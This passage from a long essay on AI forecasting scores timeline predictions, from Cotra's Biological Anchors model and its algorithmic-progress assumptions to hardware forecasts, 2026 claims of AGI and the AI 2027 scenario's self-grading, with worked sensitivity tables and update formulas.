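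In his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the results as a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. These are the dates by which somebody could afford to train the system, so it would arrive somewhat later.

### The shaded halving time

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms came from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They rebuilt six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it performed as well as AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The 2019 system needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

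She had two other pieces of evidence. Commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved its running time about every 13 months over 21 years, on unchanged hardware. Grace had studied progress in six fields in 2013, and Christiano thought her results implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then chose halving times of two to three and a half years. With these halving times, algorithms become 1.2 to 1.4 times as efficient each year, compared with about 1.7 times at the measured rate.

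She had two reasons for the slower rate. First, researchers could work directly on image recognition because it is a narrow task with a clear score, but nobody had ever trained a transformative system, so any progress towards one would have to be a by-product of progress on other tasks. Second, a transformative system might need advances in several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and movement, before its total requirement halved.

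Both reasons are about what Cotra believed, so the added years are not a safety margin. They are closest to a bias correction, because she thought that narrow benchmarks exaggerate progress, but she had no evidence that they do and no measurement of how much. She warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that there was "massive room for judgment" about the adjustment. She expected some readers to want to adjust in the opposite direction.

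The last column of the table contains a second judgement that could delay the date. For the medium-horizon network, Cotra allowed algorithms to cut the requirement by a factor of 1,000 at most during the century. Reaching that limit takes about 20 years with a two-year halving time. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it takes just over six, so they would have reached the limit by about 2026. Someone who corrected the halving time but left the limit alone would still get a date that is too late.

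### Checking the growth rates

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a revised model in 2023. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he kept Cotra's method for estimating the training requirement and added the effect of AI on AI research. This moved the median from 2053 (Alexander's review gives 2052) to 2043.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) summarises John Crox's 2025 comparison of the growth rates in these models with data that Epoch AI had since collected. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, though they ignored that developers were also running each training job for longer. Their big mistake was on algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year but which improved by about 200 per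 cent.

Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about twelve orders of magnitude. If growth is constant, the time this takes is

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

which gives 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. Counting from 2020, those are late 2041 and late 2031.

Constant growth is a simplification. A company that spends several times more on training every year will eventually run out of money, and Cotra expected spending to be much harder to increase once a training run cost tens of billions of dollars. That is one reason her median was 2052 rather than 2041. But the formula still gives a rough estimate of how much each mistake contributed.

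| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| The same, with the measured 16-month halving | 4.7-fold | 18.0 |
| The same, with Epoch's rate for algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| Epoch's rates throughout | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Cotra's adjustment accounts for less than four of the ten years. Nearly five more come from the 16-month figure, so her forecast would have been too late even if she had used that figure unchanged. Alexander explains that later research found algorithmic progress to be up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, while building the most advanced AI is a hard one. Cotra was right that the benchmark might be a poor guide, but she adjusted in the wrong direction.

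Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox enters Epoch's numbers. But in Crox's own account, the version he started from put full automation of the economy in about 2040, and Epoch's growth rates alone brought that date forward to late 2034.

Crox then lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², because he thought the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028. He also worked out three scenarios with different assumptions about growth and the difficulty of the remaining tasks. These put full automation between 2026 and 2035, and he gave 2030 as the mean.

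The 2.5 per cent was also a judgement. Crox admitted that it was hard to support with data and considered anything from 1 to 10 per cent plausible. Several of the years between Davidson's date and 2030 therefore depend on a guess about current systems rather than on better measurements of growth.

### Was the model sound?

Alexander concludes that Cotra got nearly everything right and one bad estimate spoiled the result. He is impressed that she foresaw the huge growth in spending on data centres, which few people expected in 2020. He also points out that progress since then has come largely from more computing power, as her method assumed.

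Kokotajlo's experience supports this view. He recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each input to the value he thought correct, and getting a median of about 2030. He had praised the framework for letting people change its inputs. For instance, someone who thinks data is scarcer than computing power can enter a higher requirement and a different rate of improvement.

A critic asked Kokotajlo why, if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that his intuition came first and the inputs afterwards. He replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. The critic's point also applies to Alexander's argument, because inputs that would have produced a good forecast are easy to find once everyone knows what a good forecast looks like. The growth rates that Crox used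 are better evidence, because Epoch AI had estimated them from data, but on their own they took him only as far as 2034.

Alexander concedes that several of the six biological comparisons now look wrong. He rules out the short-horizon estimate because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds, and he doubts that AI will need to handle tasks lasting years. But he says the high and low estimates cancel out. If he removes them all and keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, the date barely changes.

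A critic who replied on LessWrong later in February 2026 found this unconvincing. The critic imagined an economist who forecasts 2.5 per cent growth, basing one extreme of his range on the return of Christ and the other on aliens sharing their technology. The two extremes might cancel out, but a prime minister who learned how he had chosen them would stop trusting the middle of the range as well. The analogy is unfair to Cotra, who had reasons for each comparison, but the critic is right that a sensible average does not show that the method behind it works.

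David Schneider-Joseph made a more specific objection, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She based this partly on comparisons between other inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Schneider-Joseph noticed that most of these comparisons would have come out nearly the same twenty years earlier or later.

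The starting year matters because the model lowers the requirement every year from 2020. Suppose Cotra had made the same comparison in 2000, got the same answer, and halved the requirement every two years from then on. By 2020 it would have halved ten times, to about a thousandth of the one she used. At 3.6-fold annual growth, that brings the date forward by more than five years. The comparison with kidneys or leaves doesn't establish which starting year is right.

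The LessWrong reply also argued that Alexander dismissed Yudkowsky's expectation of new methods too quickly. From 2024, AI companies got better answers by letting models do more computation on each question. The reply estimated that GPT-5 needed at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had needed about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander thinks this change is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter defended Cotra by arguing that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person.

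Yudkowsky's reasoning about dates does not depend on who is right about this. He argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster first. When two routes can lead to the same result, it arrives on the earlier of their two dates. A model that includes only one route will therefore tend to give too late a date, even if every number in it is correct.

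Some readers suspected a less technical cause. One commenter suggested that social pressure had largely settled the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have changed something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander doubted this because Cotra had only one suitable study to work from. The commenter pointed out that when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. This shows that she had plenty of freedom to reach an earlier date, but it doesn't show why she used that freedom as she did in 2020.

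It is also too early to say how wrong Cotra's dates are. Her growth rates did not match the data, but her training requirement cannot yet be tested in the same way, and neither 2030 nor 2052 has arrived. Alexander's best evidence for the corrected date is that it agrees with what other forecasters now think. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, Cotra will have given that event a probability of a little under 10 per cent, which is a poor result but one that a good forecaster could get.

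In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky claims only that the method gives an upper bound on the date, and an early arrival would be consistent with that. But a planner in 2020 who wanted the 10th percentile would have taken 2031 from the report, and Cotra's choice about algorithms had helped make that date later.

### Giving the growth rate a range

Cotra gave the training requirement a wide distribution but used a single halving time for each comparison. In a 2022 review, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticised her forecast as too confident because she had treated algorithmic progress and the price of computation as fixed values.

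The table below is a sensitivity analysis of a simplified version of the model, showing how much the result changes when the inputs change. In every case, computing power grows at Cotra's rate. The requirement is nine, twelve or fifteen orders of magnitude away in 2020, and the halving time is 30, 16 or 8 months.

| Halving time | Nine orders of magnitude | Twelve | Fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 2036 | 2041 | 2047 |
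| 16 months | 2033 | 2038 | 2042 |
| 8 months | 2030 | 2033 | 2037 |

A forecaster who is sure of the 30-month figure uses only the top row. If she thinks its three dates are equally likely, her median is 2041 and she gives no chance to a date before 2035. If she instead thinks all nine dates are equally likely, her median is 2037 and the chance of a date before 2035 is one in three. In the middle column, going from 30 months to 8 brings the date forward by eight years, while keeping 30 months and making the requirement 1,000 times smaller brings it forward by only five. Cotra could have seen from the table that the input she had studied least could matter more than a very large error in the one she had studied most.

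The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist had noticed something like this without a formal analysis. He mainly complained that the model depended on Moore's law continuing, but added that its forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image recognition. He praised Cotra for saying where she had spent her time, but thought she had spent it on the wrong things.

A sensitivity analysis can also be falsely reassuring if the range is too narrow. If Cotra had varied the halving time only between 13 and 36 months, the range in her older evidence, the date for twelve orders of magnitude would have moved only between late 2036 and early 2042. To include 8 months, she would have had to allow that this evidence might be a poor guide to advanced AI. Her reasons for slowing the rate were reasons to doubt the measurement, so they could have justified a wider range in both directions.

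Some evidence for a faster rate already existed. A reader commenting on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had found shorter halving times for some language systems and game-playing programs. Another reader had heard that newer data suggested a halving time of about one year.

Forecasters are still unsure about this number. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimated halving times for language models, of 6, 7.5 and 8 months, but questions what they measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that much of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

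*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies AI risk, estimates that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability halves every two months. This estimate depends on subjective weights for the different levels. In the simplified model, progress at that rate would have taken until 2025 to cover twelve orders of magnitude. Transformative AI did not arrive that year, so either the rate for catching up with existing systems does not apply to building better ones, or the distance was greater than twelve orders of magnitude.

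## Scoring individual forecasts against what happened

Anyone who predicted transformative AI for 2025 was plainly wrong. Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to score because most forecasters never wrote down what they meant by it. By November 2026 several prominent people in the industry were claiming that human-level AI existed, and whether they are right depends on the definition.

### A procedure for scoring

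The scorer should begin with the forecaster's own words. In a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The essay also makes a bolder but less often quoted claim, that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. That deadline passed in 2023, while the window has four years left.

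Next, the scorer has to decide what would count as the event, preferably before looking at today's systems. Otherwise, the scorer is likely to choose a definition that those systems meet or fail depending on whether he or she wants the forecaster to be right.

The hardware date needs a separate score because a forecaster can be right about computing power and wrong about everything that was expected to follow from it. That score should use the price and unit of measurement in the original forecast.

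A forecast cannot be judged wrong until its date has passed. If someone gives human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028, its absence in 2026 does not show that she was wrong. Even its absence in 2029 would be only weak evidence against her, because she gave the same chance to its not arriving by then.

### The hardware dates

The Top500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on LINPACK, a program that solves large systems of equations. Legg drew his graph from LINPACK scores, so the list is the right test of his forecast. Moravec and Kurzweil counted simpler operations, so the list is only an approximate test of theirs.

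Moravec's 1988 book projected that 10¹³ operations per second would be available for $10 million before 2010. A note in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* says he "just about nailed this part" and gives the actual year as 2008, but the projection came true in 2003, about six years before his deadline. That year Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a machine called System X, which just passed 10¹³ for about $5.2 million. Japan's Earth Simulator had reached 3.6 × 10¹³ in 2002, although it cost hundreds of millions of dollars. By 2008 the world's fastest computer was a hundred times faster than System X.

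He also expected 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000 by 2030. Nvidia was selling a graphics card that fast for $699 in 2017, though it reached that speed with less precise arithmetic than LINPACK requires.

Both of Bostrom's date ranges were correct. He expected the best supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008, and they did so in 2005. He expected them to reach 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024, and they reached it in 2018.

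Kurzweil's forecasts were less accurate. In his 1999 book, he predicted that supercomputers would match the brain, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, in about 2010, but none reached that speed on LINPACK until 2013. He expected $1,000 to buy the same computing power in about 2020. A $699 graphics card from that year managed about 3 × 10¹³ calculations per second, several hundred times less. Counting the lower-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use would narrow the gap but not close it.

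Legg predicted about 10¹⁸ by 2020. The fastest machine at the end of that year scored 4.4 × 10¹⁷, and the American supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, so he was about two years too early. His other projection, 10²⁰ before 2030, seems likely to be further off. The fastest machine in November 2025 scored 1.8 × 10¹⁸, about four times the top speed five years earlier. Reaching 10²⁰ in time would take a further rise of more than fiftyfold in four years.

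These dates also show how long the world has had brain-sized computers, on each estimate, without an undisputed human-level AI.

| Estimate of the brain's operations per second | First supercomputer to reach it | Years from then to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Moravec, 1988) | 2002 | 24 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1998, and Bostrom's lower figure) | 2005 | 21 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 2013 | 13 |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's higher figure) | 2018 | 8 |

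Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2028. A forecaster who had added fifteen years to Kurzweil's hardware date would look very accurate, while one who had added fifteen years to Moravec's would be off by eleven years. Because the result depends on the brain estimate behind the hardware date, the outcome can't show that fifteen years was the right software allowance in general.

### Whether human-level AI has already arrived

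OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists at a briefing to the AGI era, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu. When a journalist asked if this was a formal announcement, he replied that the term AGI no longer had a role in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept.

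Brockman said more plainly elsewhere, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

Others disputed the claim. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected responses from Australian specialists. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) argued that the meaning of "AGI" had shifted since the time when only technical papers used the term.

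Huxiu contrasts four definitions of AGI. OpenAI's is based on the economic value of what a system can do, AI researcher François Chollet's on how efficiently it learns, Google DeepMind's on its profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic's on how much it speeds up research. People who agree about what Astra does can still disagree about whether it is AGI, depending on which definition they use.

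A program's score on a test can depend on the software used to run it. In ARC-AGI-3, a program has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal, with no instructions in words. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The length of the tasks a program can complete also depends on how reliable it has to be. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours if it has to succeed half the time, but only on tasks of 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

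The dispute over whether AGI has arrived doesn't prove that it hasn't, because people with different definitions could go on disagreeing about any machine. Huxiu concludes the opposite, arguing that a real arrival would end the dispute. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg predicted that sceptics would deny human-level AI had arrived when it did. Their denials aren't evidence that his forecast was right either, since there would be sceptics whether or not the machine qualified.

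The most useful verdict comes from Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, because he defined AGI first. In November 2026 he tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asking whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that someone can do with a computer. From a single prompt, the model worked out how to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console and wrote six games for it. When asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sales staff. Mollick judged it "almost" AGI because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

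His standard is stricter than "about as well as a typical person" because he compares the machine with experts, and narrower because he leaves out work with other people and most whole jobs. A reader could accept all his observations and reasonably conclude that a machine able to match a typical person at most computer work already exists. No system meets Muehlhauser's definition, which covers 95 per cent of occupations, if only because many of those occupations are physical.

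Running a business is also harder than planning one. Huxiu describes an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on rent, carelessly approved staff leave, and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

Later that month, the argument turned to superintelligence. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived, though El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and offered no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader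 who replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training.

Neither man's example settles whether human-level AI exists. A great proof is an achievement in one field, but the definition covers most intellectual work. Driving mostly tests perception and movement, so a machine could fail at it and still do most intellectual work well.

### The arrival dates

The table treats human-level AI as not yet established in late 2026. Readers who accept Brockman's view can use 2026 as the arrival date instead.

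| Forecast | Event and date | Hardware | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Machines surpass people in every important way by 2038 | Right | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, not before 2005 or after 2030 | Not scored | Right about 2005, open on 2030 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI by 2033, later given less than a 50 per cent chance | Right | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | AI improves itself beyond human intelligence in 2020 | Not scored | Wrong |
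| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level machine intelligence by 2029 | Three years too early for supercomputers, and further out for $1,000 computers | Open |
| Legg, 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI, with 2025 most likely and a 90 per cent range of 2018 to 2036 | Two years too early | Open, with the most likely year past |

Yudkowsky's date is the only one in the table that has clearly failed. He says he had moved it to 2010 by August 2000, and that date failed too. He later became a stern critic of such forecasts. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argues that hardly anyone can predict when a new development will arrive until about two years beforehand. He says people foresaw powered flight and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945.

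Moravec's forecast would also have failed if he had predicted strong AI for 2010, as the imaginary Moravec in that essay does, but by the dates in his own book it has twelve years left.

Kurzweil's forecast comes with an unusually well-defined test. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules that give each of three judges two hours with every candidate. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025, judges talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 for five minutes and identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. This would pass a loose reading of the Turing test, but it does not meet the terms of the bet.

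Vinge's forecast is harder to finish scoring. He would have been surprised if 2030 passed without superhuman intelligence, but he never gave a probability for that. Bostrom did better by adding that it was less likely than not to arrive by 2033. If it hasn't arrived by then, that will count slightly in his favour.

### Legg's proto-AGI and the meaning of 2028

At the end of 2011, Legg forecast a "proto-AGI" within eight years, the clearest of his forecasts to have expired. The system would have to learn to see, hear, move and use language, and also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

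No such system appeared by the end of 2019. In online discussions of the forecast, one person observed that crude learned versions of each ability existed separately but nobody had tried to combine them. In May 2022 Legg's company, DeepMind, announced Gato, a single neural network that could play video games, describe images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Some commenters counted Gato as a late success, and one thought a determined team could have built something good enough in 2019.

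That may be true, but Legg predicted that he would see the system, not that somebody could have built it. Gato also did not process sound. His prediction was a miss if scored strictly, and a success about two and a half years late if scored generously. That is a respectable result for a prediction about a kind of machine that nobody had designed when he described it.

In an interview from about the same time, Legg said one sign that human-level AI was getting close would be a machine that learned to play a very wide range of games from what it perceived and transferred its understanding from one game to another. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result resembles the learning Legg described. The transfer is more doubtful, because Huxiu reports that Astra invented its own notation for unfamiliar environments but discarded it after each task.

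In 2009, the mean of Legg's forecast was 2028. He has since given 2028 as his 50 per cent date, first for human-level machine intelligence, then for AGI, and in December 2025 for "minimal AGI". The curve fitted earlier puts his 2009 median at about the start of 2027, so his median has moved later by a year or two at most.

The event he is predicting may have changed more than the date he gives for it. In 2009 he wrote only "roughly human level AGI", and in the interview he called "human level" a rather vague term. If he meant what he now calls minimal AGI, the date has hardly moved. If he meant full AGI, which he now expects three to six years after minimal AGI, the date has moved to between 2031 and 2034. The word "roughly" makes minimal AGI the more natural reading.

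According to The Decoder, his new definition also requires a system to pass all the cognitive tasks typical of people. Teams with full access to its inner workings must then search for months without finding a weak point. A machine with the uneven abilities that Mollick describes could do most of what an ordinary person does and still fail, because a single weak point would disqualify it.

### Scoring a forecast that is still open

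Legg's most likely year for human-level AI, 2025, has passed. On the fitted curve, he gave it a 44 per cent chance of arriving by the end of that year and a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2026, so he thought it slightly more likely than not that it would take longer than 2025.

If the event has still not occurred by then, the forecast needs an update. The forecaster removes the part of the distribution that has passed and scales up the rest so that it adds to 100 per cent. With F(t) as the original chance of arrival by date t, the chance of arrival by a later date T becomes

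(F(T) − F(t)) ÷ (1 − F(t))

The new median is the date at which this reaches one half. For the end of 2026, F(t) is 0.504, so the original curve has to reach 0.752, which it does in mid-2031. The 10th percentile is in autumn 2027 and the 90th in early 2040. The median has moved four and a half years later, although Legg would only have had to learn that AGI had not arrived. A forecaster whose date keeps moving later in this way may be applying the same beliefs consistently.

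By the same calculation, if Legg had updated his old curve only for the time that had passed, his median in December 2025 would have been late 2030, with about a 34 per cent chance of arrival by the end of 2028. Instead, he stated that month that minimal AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. If minimal AGI is the event he had in mind in 2009, he had become more optimistic about the pace of progress, even though he repeated the same year.

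An open forecast can also get a partial score against a rival. Suppose a sceptic in 2010 gave human-level AI only a 5 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If it has not arrived by then, the sceptic gave that outcome a 95 per cent chance and Legg gave it about 50 per cent, so the evidence favours the sceptic by 1.9 to 1. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should then consider the sceptic's forecast about twice as likely to be the better one.

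If Astra counts, the event happened in 2026. Legg's curve gives that year a probability of about 7 per cent. If the sceptic spread his 5 per cent evenly over seventeen years, he gave it 0.3 per cent, and the evidence favours Legg by more than 20 to 1. If Astra doesn't count, Legg is slightly behind the sceptic, so the comparison depends on the definition.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) starts from trends in AI systems and doesn't use an estimate of the brain's computing power. In its scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, though their medians were later. They also made many dated predictions along the way, so readers can check the scenario's pace before its main event is due.

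In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It estimated how fast each measured quantity was moving compared with the scenario, and put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, the scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5 per cent. AI's help with AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

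Dividing the scenario's time spans by the relative pace of progress gives revised dates. The scenario's 2027 begins about 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, those spans become 32 and 51 months, so the events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

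The overall figure was calculated by averaging the predictions within each category and then combining the categories. A simple average of all fifteen predictions is higher, at 75 per cent, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Choosing the method that gives the lower score counts in the authors' favour.

One of their entries shows why the original wording matters. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central path of their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they published, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the fair score for the forecast readers saw, and the 1.04 figure helps to judge the model.

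In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, because the group had stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the missed SWE-bench prediction. It acknowledged that the scenario's section on mid-2026 was less accurate. As far as the group could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort. Leading American companies had not reached the predicted level of security.

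When the group published later dates, some critics treated the result as already known. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described the forecasters as "backpedaling". Marcus may turn out to be right about 2027, but a forecast has to be scored against what happened, not against a revised forecast, and the group did not keep the later dates. The table covers three milestones, so a date can be compared only with the other date for the same milestone.

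| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| January 2026 | AGI | End of 2030 |
| January 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human AI researchers | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

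The April revision comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November revision followed a report from METR, a research group that measures AI abilities. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that AI progress there was at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

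Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In these forecasts, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development by much.

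Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 per cent chance. Either the model or the measurement may have been wrong. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say by how much.

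In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi thought that the report should have surprised people less. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and warned against plans that work only if the crucial events happen that year.

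Evidence from other companies suggests a slower pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the scenario's projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than the scenario implied. Naam suspects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to mark the answers, while real work is messier.

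The two findings could both be right. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had released less detail, while METR's estimate concerned only Anthropic. The findings also measure different things, since a company's research can speed up before its systems can handle long, untidy jobs alone. The scenario cannot be fully judged until the end of 2027.

### The forecasts that people remember

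Much of Kokotajlo's reputation comes from a forecast he published in 2021 about the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that he got everything right, then lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, though he had expected this in mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he had expected. The record is impressive, but it is also why so many people read his next forecast, and few readers looked for the 2021 predictions by other people that went badly.

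Suppose 200 people each pick a year between 2001 and 2050 at random. On average, four of them will name the right year, whichever year in that range it is. People will ask those four about their methods and overlook the other 196, even though all 200 guessed at random.

*2025 in AI predictions* scores predictions that would otherwise be easy to forget. Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which it marks as mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI, defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could, by the end of that year, but it did not. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward. That did not happen either,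 though less than eleven months after the deadline Alpöge announced his proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, produced with a rival company's model.

The six forecasters in the table of arrival dates are also a selected sample. Most of them are famous enough to score because they became important in the field and because their dates still seem worth discussing in the 2020s. People who predicted human-level AI for 1995 or 2200 are no longer discussed. Their absence makes the forecasts of the time look closer to one another, and perhaps closer to the truth, than they were.

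## What collections of forecasts and expert surveys show

Correcting for a bias requires measuring it, and a handful of famous forecasts is too small a sample for that. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled a larger sample for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950. They found 257. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

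### Turning statements into dates

Very few of the 95 predictions came with a probability, so Stuart Armstrong read each one and reduced it to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the year given a 50 per cent chance if a forecaster named one, and the median answer if the source was a survey. Some forecasters had predicted something short of human-level AI or something beyond it. He didn't adjust their dates, because there were few of them and about as many of one kind as the other.

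Rules like these can change a forecast's date by decades. AI Impacts, which later cleaned up the collection as the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, gave the example of two people who say that AI will come "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same, but taking midpoints could put their forecasts fifty years apart. AI Impacts instead used the earliest year in which each person implied that AI was more likely than not. After it removed duplicates and survey results, 65 forecasts remained, with a median of 2037 by this method and 2030 by Armstrong's.

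Armstrong and Sotala found fifty-year gaps between the experts' dates. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years ahead, and 34 of the 95 forecasts fell between 16 and 25. The fifteen forecasts that had already failed by 2012 showed the same pattern. This suggested that newer forecasters might be repeating an old mistake, although the failed forecasts were bound to be short-range because their dates had to have passed by 2012. In his blog post *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong also noted that nobody before the 1990s had given a date more than fifty years away. People who thought AI was very distant tended to call it impossible, so their views were not in the data.

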